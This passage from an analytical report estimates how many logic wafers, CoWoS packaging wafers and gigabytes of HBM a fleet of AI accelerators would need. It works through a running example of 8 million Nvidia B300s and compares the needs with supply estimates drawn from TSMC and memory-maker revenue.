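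The addition for the B300s in the running example is similar. A Blackwell rack has 72 GPUs, 36 Grace CPUs and 18 switch chips, all from the N5 family. Vera has 227 billion transistors, 2.2 times as many as Grace according to Chu and colleagues, so Grace would have about 103 billion. One Blackwell die has 104 billion, so Grace is plausibly close to a full-sized die, though transistor counts are only a rough guide to area. The example's 8 million GPUs would come with 4 million Graces and 2 million switches, which would add 135,000 to 160,000 wafers and bring the total to about 625,000. The total would be somewhat lower in practice, because Nvidia also sells some Blackwells in smaller servers with other companies' CPUs.

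Memory also uses some logic wafers now. Up to HBM3E, the type in the B300, memory makers produced each stack's base die on their own DRAM lines. For HBM4, the type in Rubin, SK hynix and Samsung make the base die on a logic process. If each base die is 11 by 11 mm, the footprint that Epoch AI assumes for an HBM stack, the eight in a Rubin total 968 mm², more than the area of a single GPU computing die. Small dies waste less of the wafer and have better yields, so at a 90 percent yield the base dies take about 0.02 of a wafer per GPU, compared with 0.06 for the GPU's own dies. The 2.5 million Rubins that match 20 million H100e would need about 50,000 wafers for base dies.

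Those wafers should not go into the N3 total. SK hynix has TSMC make its base dies on an older 12 nm-class process, and Samsung makes its own on its 4 nm lines, so neither company's base dies use N3 capacity that GPUs need.

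## From chips to packaging wafers

After the logic wafers come the packaging wafers, the discs of interposers that carry the dies and memory. When analysts quote CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, these are the wafers they mean. To find how many a scenario needs, Epoch AI uses this formula:

packaging wafers = packages ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

The number of packages per wafer depends on the size of the interposer, which has grown with every recent Nvidia generation. The interposer's material limits how large it can be.

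### The three versions of CoWoS

TSMC's description of the technology, *CoWoS*, lists three versions. The original, CoWoS-S, has a solid silicon interposer. TSMC has to stitch several exposures together to make an interposer larger than a single reticle. The thin silicon may also crack or peel as it gets larger, according to *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023). TSMC offers CoWoS-S up to 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 mm².

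CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper wiring. The layers are more flexible and cheaper, but the wires cannot be as fine. TSMC has made CoWoS-R in volume since 2023. According to Patel and colleagues, AMD designed its MI300 accelerator for CoWoS-R and then moved it to CoWoS-S, probably because of concerns about warping and heat.

CoWoS-L combines the two. Most of the interposer is moulded material with copper wiring, and TSMC embeds small silicon bridges in it where neighbouring dies need dense connections. Small bridges are easier to make than one large slab of silicon, so the interposer can keep growing. The first CoWoS-L product, with a 3.5-reticle interposer, went into volume production in 2024. Blackwell was Nvidia's first chip to use bridges, according to TechInsights' teardown, *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025).

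Capacity for one version of CoWoS can't always be used for another. Epoch AI cites industry reports that CoWoS-S inventory was building up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L was still in short supply. A total for all CoWoS lines can therefore look sufficient when the lines a particular chip needs are full.

### How many packages fit on a wafer

The number of packages per wafer depends on the size of the interposer, which can be estimated from the parts that sit on it. An H100 has one 814 mm² die, about 26 by 31 mm, with three memory sites on each side. One of the six sites holds a dummy. If each memory stack takes up 11 by 11 mm, as Epoch AI estimates, the parts occupy a rectangle of 48 by 33 mm. Allowing 2 mm in each direction for gaps and margins gives an interposer of 50 by 35 mm, or 1,750 mm², about two reticles. On a wafer with 294 mm of usable diameter, 28 of these fit in straight rows and columns.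 The approximation used earlier for dies gives only 23, but it is too crude for pieces this large, so it is better to draw the grid and count.

A B300 has two dies, one above the other, with four memory stacks on each side. The same method gives an interposer of about 55 by 54 mm, or 3.5 reticles, which matches TSMC's figure for its first CoWoS-L product. Sixteen fit on a wafer, which is also the number in Nvidia's film about Blackwell.

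The figures for Rubin are less certain. TrendForce's *TSMC Advances Panel-Level Packaging, CoPoS Pilot Line Reportedly Set for June Completion* (2026) relays a Taiwanese newspaper's figures of 5.5 reticles for Rubin's interposer and seven packages per wafer, or in some cases as few as four. Slightly more than seven would fit on a wafer. A square of 5.5 reticles has sides of 69 mm, and a three-by-three block of them just fits inside the usable circle, though any allowance for the saw's path would reduce the nine to eight.

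The 5.5-reticle figure may itself be too high. Rubin's two computing dies and eight memory stacks cover about 2,700 mm², while a 5.5-reticle interposer covers 4,700 mm². The two small communication dies can account for only part of the difference. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, an interposer that size has room for twelve memory stacks, four more than Rubin has.

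Analysts' estimates for 2027 provide a rough cross-check. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* reports forecasts of 1.2 million CoWoS wafers for Nvidia and 5 million Vera CPUs. If every Vera were paired with two Rubins, that would be 10 million Rubins, or about eight working packages per wafer. The true number per wafer would be lower if Nvidia sells some Veras without GPUs, and higher if some of the wafers carry Blackwells. Seven to nine packages per wafer seems reasonable, and seven is the cautious choice.

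Nvidia originally planned a much larger package for Rubin Ultra, Rubin's successor, with four computing dies and sixteen memory stacks. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) put its size at 7.5 to 8 reticles. In TrendForce's August 2026 comparison of packaging formats, only four eight-reticle interposers fit on a wafer, and they cover less than 40 percent of it. The H100's interposers cover almost 70 percent.

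By June, Nvidia had reportedly dropped the four-die design. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, gave the reason as "manufacturing execution concerns". James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, also described the replacement as a two-die part, with half the compute per package. A scenario that relies on the original specification would therefore need twice as many Rubin Ultras. The number of packaging wafers might hardly change, because a wafer holds either four of the four-die packages (16 dies) or seven to nine of the two-die packages (14 to 18 dies).

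### The running example

The running example requires 8 million B300s. At 16 packages per wafer and a packaging yield of 90 percent, that takes about 556,000 packaging wafers, or 46,000 a month. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 in all of 2025.

The table shows what the same 20 million H100e would take with other chips, also at a yield of 90 percent. The H100 would do slightly better than its row shows, because CoWoS-S is a more mature process. The row for the cancelled Rubin Ultra assumes that each of its dies would match one of Rubin's.

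| Chip | Interposer size in reticles | Packages per wafer | Computing dies per wafer | H100e per wafer, before losses | Packaging wafers for 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 2 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 794,000 |
| B300 | 3.5 | 16 | 32 | 40 | 556,000 |
| Rubin | 5.5 | 7–9 | 14–18 | 56–72 | 310,000–400,000 |
| Rubin Ultra, four dies (cancelled) | 7.5–8 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 350,000 |

Each step from the H100 to Rubin roughly halves the number of packages per wafer, but compute per wafer still rises because each package provides much more compute. Growth in the number of accelerators therefore depends on which chips are packaged as well as on CoWoS capacity. TSMC plans to double that capacity to 260,000 wafers a month by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), but the number of accelerators may not double with it.

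If a packaging line handles 100,000 wafers a month, all for B300s, it produces 1.6 million packages a month, ignoring losses. If the line doubles in size and the new half makes Rubins at seven per wafer, output rises 44 percent to 2.3 million packages. If the whole doubled line makes Rubins, output falls to 1.4 million. In the mixed case, though, compute grows to about 2.4 times its original level, from 4 million H100e a month to 9.6 million.

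Packages per wafer and compute per package should come from the same chip. Combining another chip's 16 packages per wafer with Rubin's 8 H100e per package would give 128 H100e per wafer, about twice what any chip in the table achieves.

Interposers will probably keep growing. TSMC's roadmap, as Tom's Hardware describes it, has interposers reaching 9.5 reticles in 2027 and 14 in 2028. A 14-reticle interposer would cover about 12,000 mm², so only two or three would fit on a wafer. A check of a scenario for 2029 or 2030 therefore can't use today's number of packages per wafer.

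### What a failed package wastes

Epoch AI attributes the end of Blackwell's early packaging problems to a change in one of the masks, the patterned plates used in lithography. In May, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) covered TSMC's claim of packaging yields above 98 percent, a figure that the roadmap presented at TSMC's symposium gave for packages of 5.5 reticles. In August, TSMC said yields were consistently above 98 percent across several customers' AI products, with some at 99 percent, according to TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026).

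At a packaging yield of 98 percent, the running example would need 510,000 packaging wafers instead of 556,000. At 65 percent, Epoch AI's low case for early Blackwells, it would need 769,000. The example uses 90 percent because TSMC has an interest in reporting a high number and has not explained what it counts. The 98 percent figure may leave out packages that fail in final testing, or the work of outside firms. If it does cover everything, using 90 percent overstates the number of wafers needed by about 9 percent, which is less than the uncertainty in die yield.

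When a package fails, its dies and memory are lost too, because solder and hardened resin hold them in place before the whole package can be tested. At a packaging yield of 90 percent, the running example loses about 890,000 packages, containing 1.8 million good dies and 7.1 million memory stacks. The dies alone are equivalent to about 48,000 logic wafers. At 98 percent, the losses fall to about 330,000 dies and 1.3 million stacks.

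Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US accelerator designers spent $8.3 billion on CoWoS packaging in 2025, $7 billion on logic dies and $31.5 billion on HBM. On those figures, a failed package also destroys logic dies and memory worth more than four times what the packaging cost.

Larger packages are riskier because more parts have to be attached without a fault. A B300 has ten parts, two dies and eight memory stacks. If each were attached successfully 99 percent of the time, independently of the rest, only 90 percent of packages would work. A 98 percent yield would require 99.8 percent for each part. With the same 99.8 percent, a Rubin Ultra with four dies and sixteen stacks would yield 96 percent, and the extra warping of a larger interposer would lower that further. This is a simple model, but it helps to explain why TrendForce's report on the Rubin Ultra gave yield and cost as reasons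 for staying with two dies.

### Processors that use the same lines

Epoch AI estimates that accelerators designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. Some of the rest went to smaller designers, and some was probably idle. Networking chips and reprogrammable chips also use CoWoS.

Server CPUs are taking up more packaging capacity. The estimates in Digital Citizen put AMD's Venice processor at about 50,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 270,000 in 2027, as shipments grow from 1.25 million to 6.75 million, or 25 processors per wafer in both years. The estimates are probably Morgan Stanley's, since *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) attributes a similar forecast to the bank. The bank expects AI agents to raise demand for CPUs, which run the programs that agents use.

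Total CoWoS demand in the same estimates grows from 1.4 million wafers to 2.7 million, so Venice's share would rise from under 4 percent to 10 percent. At seven Rubins per wafer and 90 percent yield, the extra 220,000 wafers for Venice could instead carry about 1.4 million Rubins. These would provide 11 million H100e, more than half of the running example.

The actual loss of accelerators would be smaller if Venice uses a different version of CoWoS from Rubin, or if Nvidia would have lacked the memory for those extra Rubins anyway. The figures are also one analyst's projection for a product that has only begun to ship. Even so, a check for 2027 should subtract the CPUs' share of CoWoS supply before comparing the rest with a scenario's accelerators. That share was small enough to ignore until recently.

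### Ways round CoWoS

Buyers have good reason to look for other suppliers. In October 2026 TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Packages made by another method use none of TSMC's packaging wafers, so the check should subtract them from the package count before applying the formula. They still need the same logic wafers and memory.

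Outside packaging firms such as SPIL and Amkor are the only alternative that already handles large volumes of AI chips. SemiMedia's *AI demand keeps 3nm and CoWoS capacity tight through 2027* (2026) reports that the shortage is sending these firms more orders.

Some firms also have their own alternatives to CoWoS-L. SPIL's FOEB embeds silicon bridges in layers of copper wiring, and FOCoS, from the Taiwanese packaging company ASE, connects processors and memory through up to twelve such layers. Neither needs a large silicon interposer from a foundry. It is unclear how many accelerators ship on them. Samsung can also package chips for other companies, but *The GPU Tsunami* (Bajarin, 2026) rates its capacity for outside customers as far below TSMC's.

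Intel's EMIB replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate, the base of the package, so the number of packages no longer depends on how many interposers fit on a round wafer. It should also be cheaper if yields are similar. Customers can have TSMC make the dies and use Intel only for packaging, which Bajarin considers Intel's most realistic way into the AI chip business.

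Intel has shipped EMIB in its own processors for years. EMIB-T, the version meant for the largest AI packages, is not yet shipping in high volume. According to TrendForce, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told investors in summer 2026 that the company was working towards high-volume production in time for customers' 2027 launches. TrendForce also cautions that nobody has fully proved EMIB-T's performance and reliability at scale. EMIB-T also has a size problem. SemiAnalysis saw severe warping in a 240 by 240 mm sample that Intel showed at a 2026 conference, although that sample was many times larger than any planned accelerator.

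Panel-sized packaging replaces the round wafer with a large rectangular sheet, which wastes much less space at the edges. According to a comparison published by TrendForce, a 300 mm wafer fits four eight-reticle interposers, a 510 by 515 mm panel fits 36, and a 600 by 600 mm panel fits 49. The largest panel has about five times the area of the wafer but holds twelve times as many interposers.

Panels are not in volume production for large AI packages. TSMC was due to complete a pilot line for its version, CoPoS, in June 2026, and TrendForce reports that the industry expects volume production in 2028 or 2029. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Feynman AI Chip Poised to Break the CoWoS Size Barrier* reports that Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Asian suppliers, expects it in 2028, perhaps first for Nvidia's Feynman chips. ASE and Powertech, both Taiwanese firms, are also expanding their panel lines.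 The main technical obstacle is warping, which gets worse as panels get larger.

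## From chips to high-bandwidth memory

Memory takes a chain of short conversions, from packages to gigabytes (GB), from gigabytes to stacks, and from stacks to DRAM wafers:

gigabytes of HBM = packages × gigabytes per package ÷ packaging yield

stacks = gigabytes of HBM ÷ gigabytes per stack

DRAM wafers = stacks × dies per stack ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

Epoch AI uses the first formula but also multiplies by the price per gigabyte, because public estimates of the HBM market are in dollars. That works for past years, when prices are roughly known, but it's risky for a forecast. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) reports that Micron's average DRAM price per bit rose by more than 60 percent in one quarter, while its bit shipments rose by a few percent. A check in dollars could count a price rise as extra output, so this check uses gigabytes.

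### Layers and generations

Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias run up through an HBM stack. A stack's capacity depends on how many memory dies it has and how much each die stores. Memory makers rate dies in gigabits (Gb), and eight gigabits make a gigabyte (GB), so a 24 Gb die holds 3 GB. In HBM3E, the type in Blackwell, a stack of eight such dies holds 24 GB and a stack of twelve holds 36 GB. The H100 uses the older HBM3, in stacks of 16 GB.

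According to StorageNewsletter's *JEDEC and Industry Leaders Collaborate to Release JESD270-4 HBM4 Standard* (2025), the next generation, HBM4, allows stacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16 dies, with 24 or 32 Gb each. A stack can therefore hold up to 64 GB, but twelve 24 Gb dies hold 36 GB, as they do in HBM3E, so the generation alone doesn't determine a stack's capacity.

HBM4 is mainly an improvement in speed. It doubles the number of data connections between a stack and the processor to 2,048. At the standard's top rate of 8 gigabits per second per connection, a stack can move 2 terabytes per second, compared with about 1.2 for HBM3E, according to a guide by the engineering software firm Siemens (2026). Nvidia wants about 11 gigabits per second per connection, or 2.8 terabytes per second per stack. Chiam and colleagues report that memory makers struggle to reach that speed at acceptable yields, and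 that Micron was behind SK hynix and Samsung in March 2026.

Taller stacks also fail more often. At the 99 percent success rate per bond used earlier, only about 85 percent of sixteen-die stacks would work, and each failure wastes more good dies.

### How much memory an accelerator has

Nvidia put 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on the H100, 192 GB on the B200 and 288 GB on the B300. The B200 and B300 both have eight stacks of memory, but each B300 stack has twelve dies instead of eight. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI attributes this to the growth in memory per chip and to US export restrictions, which cut off Chinese buyers and left more memory for American ones.

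Rubin also has 288 GB, in eight twelve-die stacks of HBM4. Micron began shipping HBM4 for it in March 2026, according to S&P Global (2026).

Google's TPU v7 has 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory. Chiam and colleagues expect one of its successors, the TPU v8AX, to move from eight-die to twelve-die stacks, as Amazon's Trainium3 does. With 24 Gb dies, that would give 216 GB in a package with six stacks, or 288 GB with eight.

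Rubin Ultra's memory is much less certain. The original four-die design had about 1 TB of HBM4E, the generation after HBM4. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* relayed a report that Nvidia was testing versions with 192 GB and 256 GB because it might not be able to buy enough HBM. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a move from twelve-die stacks to eight-die stacks. The two reports are consistent, since eight stacks of eight dies hold 192 GB with 24 Gb dies and 256 GB with 32 Gb dies.

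The worry about supply was reasonable, since Micron's chief executive said in June that the company could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' HBM demand (The Next Web, 2026). A scenario that includes Rubin Ultra should be checked at both ends of the range of memory per package, because a million packages need about 1 billion GB of HBM as announced and about 0.2 billion GB in the version with the least memory.

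The table shows memory per package, per computing die and per H100e on the 8-bit measure. The last row assumes the two-die design that Shilov described. Both Rubin Ultra rows assume that each die matches one of Rubin's.

| Chip | GB per package | GB per computing die | GB per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| H200 | 141 | 141 | 141 |
| B200 | 192 | 96 | 76 |
| TPU v7 | 192 | 96 | 83 |
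| B300 | 288 | 144 | 114 |
| Rubin | 288 | 144 | about 36 |
| Rubin Ultra, as announced | 1,024 | 256 | about 64 |
| Rubin Ultra, versions in testing | 192–256 | 96–128 | about 24–32 |

From the B200 to the B300, memory grows by half on every measure, because the chip's 8-bit speed did not change. From the B300 to Rubin, memory per package and per die stays the same, but memory per H100e falls by about two-thirds. These per-H100e results depend on how the H100e is defined: if it is defined by TPP, a B300 counts as 3.8 H100e and has 76 GB per H100e, the same as a B200.

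### Which ratio the scenario holds fixed

Anyone who projects memory demand from compute has to hold one of these ratios constant, and many writers don't say which. If Rubins supply 20 million H100e and memory per package stays at 288 GB, they need 0.72 billion GB before packaging losses. If memory per H100e instead stays at the B300's 114 GB, the same compute needs 2.3 billion GB, more than three times as much.

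For a chip with a published specification, memory per package is the only ratio the reader needs. For chips beyond the published roadmap, the choice of ratio depends on what the chips are for. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, noted that a Rubin Ultra with less memory could make AI developers reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models. If a model's parameters and working data take up 4,000 GB, they fit on 14 packages with 288 GB each or 21 packages with 192 GB each. Both options use 4,032 GB of HBM, so the leaner chip saves no memory and the developer needs 50% more packages.

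Chips with less memory per H100e save memory when arithmetic sets the number of packages, as it often does in training. A scenario with many AI agents working in parallel is closer to the case where memory capacity sets the number. If its writer assumes that memory per H100e will keep falling as fast as it does from the B300 to Rubin, they should explain how all those agents will fit in memory.

### The running example

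The 8 million B300s in the running example hold 2.3 billion GB. At a packaging yield of 90 percent, suppliers have to provide 2.56 billion GB, or 71 million stacks of 36 GB each.

Because the H100 has 80 GB of memory, a reader might assume 80 GB per package or per H100e. The table shows how much high-bandwidth memory the same 20 million H100e would need under each assumption, including packaging losses.

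| Assumption | HBM needed (billion GB) | Share of the correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million B300s at 288 GB | 2.56 | 100% |
| 8 million packages at 80 GB | 0.71 | 28% |
| 20 million H100e at 80 GB | 1.78 | 69% |
| 2.5 million Rubins at 288 GB | 0.80 | (a different chip) |

Using the H100's memory for each package understates the memory needed by a factor of 3.6. Using it for each H100e is a smaller error but still leaves out almost a third of the memory. The second row also happens to be close to the correct figure for Rubins, so a reader who checked the total against another Rubin forecast might not notice the error.

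Counts of stacks are similarly ambiguous, because stacks come in several sizes. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024. Epoch AI assumes that most of them held 16 GB, because Huawei's Ascend 910B chip has 64 GB in four stacks. At 16 GB each, the 7 million stacks would hold 112 million GB. At the B300's 36 GB per stack, they would hold 252 million GB.

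### From stacks to DRAM wafers

The last formula uses the number of memory dies that fit on a wafer. The approximation used earlier for logic dies gives about 500 if each die is as large as a stack's 11 by 11 mm footprint. The true number is probably a little higher, because the moulding makes a stack slightly wider than its dies.

With its base die, a twelve-die HBM3E stack takes thirteen dies from DRAM wafers, so the example's 71 million stacks need about 924 million.

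Yield is the weak point of this estimate because suppliers don't publish it. The yield figure has to account for dies that fail before stacking and whole stacks that fail afterwards. Bonding alone could ruin more than a tenth of twelve-die stacks. The example assumes that 70 percent of dies end up in a working stack, which is a guess.

At a 70 percent yield, a wafer provides 350 usable dies, and the example needs 2.6 million DRAM wafers, or 220,000 a month. It needs 2.2 million wafers at 85 percent and 3.4 million at 55 percent. Each B300 therefore takes about a third of a DRAM wafer, compared with about 0.06 of a logic wafer for its computing dies.

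Because of this uncertainty, it is better to compare need and supply in gigabytes wherever a supply figure in gigabytes exists. Wafer counts are useful for estimating how much ordinary memory a factory gives up to make HBM.

### Why HBM takes three to four times as many wafers

Micron says HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and expects the ratio to rise with each generation. *Q2-25 FY24 Earnings Release and Analyst Call*, an investor's notes on a 2025 Micron call, gives a ratio of three to one for HBM3E and more than four to one for HBM4E. Chiam and colleagues put the ratio for HBM4 at nearly four to one.

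Some of the difference comes from yield. If 90 percent of ordinary DRAM dies work and 70 percent of HBM dies end up in a good stack, HBM needs 1.3 times as many wafers for that reason alone. Base dies add another 8 percent. If the total ratio is three to one, a factor of about 2.2 remains. Most of it must come from the dies themselves, which would store less than half as many bits per square millimetre as ordinary ones.

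HBM dies store less because through-silicon vias pass through every die in the stack, taking up space that could hold memory cells. HBM also needs circuits to drive far more data connections than an ordinary memory chip has. According to Siemens, HBM3E has a sixfold increase in the number of vias, which supply power more evenly through the stack. HBM4 then doubles the data connections and, according to the standards body's announcement on Business Wire, the number of independent channels per stack. Both changes take more area. Nvidia's speed targets reduce usable output further, because dies that work but run too slowly can't be used in Rubin.

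The rising wafer ratio reduces the saving from newer chips. Rubins would need 69 percent less HBM than B300s to provide the same 20 million H100e. But if HBM4 takes four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same capacity, and HBM3E takes three times as many, Rubins would need only 58 percent fewer wafers.

Most checks also leave out the ordinary DRAM installed alongside the accelerators. Chiam and colleagues give figures of 512 GB for each Grace CPU and 1,536 GB for each Vera. With one CPU for every two GPUs, that is 256 GB per Blackwell package and 768 GB per Rubin package, more than twice Rubin's HBM. If a wafer can hold three times as much ordinary DRAM as HBM, one that makes about 970 GB of HBM3E could make about 2,900 GB of ordinary DRAM.

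| | 8 million B300s | 2.5 million Rubins |
|---|---|---|
| HBM (billion GB) | 2.56 | 0.80 |
| Wafers for HBM (million) | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary DRAM for CPUs (billion GB) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Wafers for ordinary DRAM (million) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| All DRAM wafers (million) | 3.3 | 1.8 |

In total, Rubins save a little less than half of the wafers. The B300 total is somewhat high, because Blackwells in servers without Grace may come with less memory.

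### What this leaves for phones and PCs

Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM makes up about 9 percent of the DRAM bits that customers want in 2026. HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, so that share takes 22 to 28 percent of the wafers.

The running example's 2.56 billion GB of HBM is about 60 percent of the 2026 HBM demand that the same figures imply. The wafers used to make it could have made 7.7 billion GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 960 million phones with 8 GB each. The market research firm IDC expects the whole industry to ship 953 million phones in 2027.

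IDC forecast in December 2026 that phone shipments would fall 14 percent in 2026 and another 12.6 percent in 2027, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). That would leave them about a quarter below the 1.27 billion shipped in 2025. PC shipments would fall by almost as much, to 227 million, the lowest since 2005. IDC mainly blames demand from AI data centres. It says that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the flash memory used for storage.

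That half covers more than HBM, including NAND, which HBM doesn't use, as well as ordinary server memory and contracts that may have little to do with AI. Taking it as the share of DRAM already going to accelerators would give roughly twice the true figure.

Higher memory prices affect the cheapest phones most. An extra $30 for memory adds 20 percent to the cost of a $150 phone but 3 percent to the cost of a $1,000 phone. Phone makers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) reports that IDC now forecasts 180 million for 2027. These phones' share of the market would fall from 42 percent to 19 percent. iPhone shipments would fall by less than 3 percent in 2027, and higher prices would raise the industry's total revenue slightly.

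IDC has revised its smartphone forecasts considerably. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a steeper fall for 2026 than IDC does now, but IDC has since cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones. Shipments are clearly falling. IDC counted 255 million phones in the third quarter and expects no recovery before 2028 (*Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

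Falling phone and PC sales could supply some of the memory that an ambitious scenario needs. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent cut in consumer shipments, close to what IDC now expects by 2027, would free 27.7 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM, equal to nearly 80 percent of 2026's HBM demand. But if HBM3E takes three times as much wafer capacity per bit, the same wafers would make only 1.15 billion GB of it, about 27 percent of that demand and enough for 3.6 million B300s. At four to one, they would make enough HBM4 for 2.7 million Rubins.

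Even that is probably too generous. Most of the phones that disappear are cheap Android models, which have less memory than average, so losing a quarter of the phones frees less than a quarter of the memory. AI servers also need more ordinary DRAM, and can use some of the memory freed from phones.

Memory makers also have less reason than before to move wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Ordinary DRAM rose so much in price in early 2026 that its profit margins approached or passed those on HBM contracts. Chiam and colleagues therefore expect that buyers will have to pay more for HBM in 2027 to get memory makers to move wafers to it. Each wafer moved makes ordinary DRAM scarcer and more expensive, which raises the price HBM buyers have to offer.

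A scenario writer could count the freed memory twice. In March, Chiam and colleagues believed that memory makers had already planned for consumer shipments to fall by 10 to 15 percent, and IDC's figures for 2026 are in that range. A forecast of HBM output based on those plans already includes the wafers freed from phones and PCs in 2026, so a scenario writer can add only the wafers that a deeper fall would free.

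## Measuring supply and finding which input runs out first

The running example needs about 478,000 logic wafers, 556,000 packaging wafers and 2.56 billion GB of HBM. No supplier publishes its output in those units, so a reader has to work out supply from the revenue that TSMC and the memory makers report and from analysts' estimates of capacity.

### Logic wafers from TSMC's revenue

Every quarter TSMC reports its revenue and the percentage of its wafer revenue that came from each process node. Epoch AI converts this into wafers:

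wafers = wafer revenue × the node's share ÷ price per wafer

TSMC (2025) reported revenue of $33.1 billion for the third quarter of 2025, with N3 making up 23 percent of wafer sales. Multiplying the two gives $7.6 billion, which is too high because total revenue includes more than wafers. Advanced packaging alone brought in just over a tenth of TSMC's 2025 revenue, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary and transcript of the company's January 2026 earnings call. Epoch AI puts N3 revenue for the quarter at $6.64 billion, or 332,000 wafers at $20,000 each. It divides that by TSMC's 90 percent share of world capacity to get 369,000 wafers worldwide.

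The weak point is the price of an N3 wafer, for which Epoch AI uses the same range of $17,000 to $22,000 every quarter. Its counts of TSMC's N3 wafers for 2025 are 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter, which could mean the real average price was above $20,000.

The error can be much larger in a shortage. TSMC's revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and N3 made up 33 percent of wafer revenue, according to a Chinese-language account of the October earnings call (张 2026, *台积电法说会*). If wafer sales are still about 87 percent of revenue, the same method gives 670,000 N3 wafers, two-thirds more than at the end of 2025. TSMC has been converting N5 tools to N3, but the first of its additional N3 fabs does not start volume production until 2027, so higher prices probably explain much of the rise.

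Wafer counts suggest total N3 output of about 1.5 million wafers in 2026, while the revenue method gives more than 2 million. Chiam and colleagues expected phones to use 437,000 N3 wafers and AI to use just under 60 percent of the total. If phones make up three-quarters of the rest, the total is about 1.5 million. TSMC would also make about that many if it kept up the rate SemiAnalysis gives for the last quarter of 2025 throughout 2026. The check below uses 1.5 million and returns to the higher figure where the difference matters.

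### Packaging wafers from year-end rates

Analysts usually estimate TSMC's packaging capacity in wafers per month at the end of a year. Epoch AI interpolates linearly between year-end estimates to get a rate for each month, then adds up the monthly figures.

Multiplying the year-end rate by twelve is a common mistake. At the end of 2025 TSMC could process about 70,000 wafers a month, a rate of 840,000 a year. But it had started the year at about 37,500 a month, so its capacity over the whole year was about 650,000 wafers. The running example would take 86 percent of that capacity, compared with 66 percent of the 840,000.

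| Year | Year-end rate (wafers a month) | Capacity over the year | Year-end rate × 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 37,500 | 0.31 million | 0.45 million |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 0.65 million | 0.84 million |
| 2026 | 130,000 | 1.2 million | 1.6 million |
| 2027 | 200,000 | 2.0 million | 2.4 million |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 2.8 million | 3.1 million |

The rates for 2024 and 2025 are the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. The later ones are much less certain. AsiaAI.FYI, which uses AI to summarise Asian news reports, gives 130,000 for the end of 2026 and 260,000 "by 2028", which is assumed here to mean the end of 2028. Both figures come from one Taiwanese article. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives the 2027 figure as a minimum and attributes it to market chatter. Epoch AI's range for the end of 2026 is lower, at 90,000 to 110,000, and using its midpoint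 would cut that year's total to about 1 million wafers.

TSMC's public statements fit the higher figures. The company expects CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. Five years of 80 percent growth would multiply capacity by about 19, so if TSMC reaches 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, it would have started from about 10,600 at the end of 2022. That is plausible given Epoch AI's range of 13,000 to 16,000 at the end of 2023.

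Chips that ship in 2026 use packaging capacity from about two months earlier, so the relevant window is November 2025 through October 2026. Using that window cuts the estimate of the year's supply from 1.2 million wafers to about 1.1 million. The reduction is larger when capacity is growing faster.

### Memory from suppliers' revenue

Memory makers report HBM sales only now and then, so Epoch AI estimates the whole market from one company at a time:

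HBM market = company's HBM revenue ÷ company's share of the HBM market

SK hynix said HBM was about 30 percent of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40 percent in the fourth. Multiplying these percentages by its DRAM revenue gives its HBM revenue. Micron said its HBM sales passed $1 billion in one fiscal quarter of 2025 and approached $2 billion two quarters later. The market shares come from the research firm Counterpoint.

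An error in market share matters more when the supplier is small. If Micron sells $2 billion of HBM and has 20 percent of the market, the market is $10 billion. If its share is really 23 percent, the market is $8.7 billion, or 13 percent less. For a company with 60 percent, the same three-point error changes the estimate by only 5 percent. Epoch AI therefore checks its quarterly figures against Micron's annual totals for the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and trusts the annual figures more.

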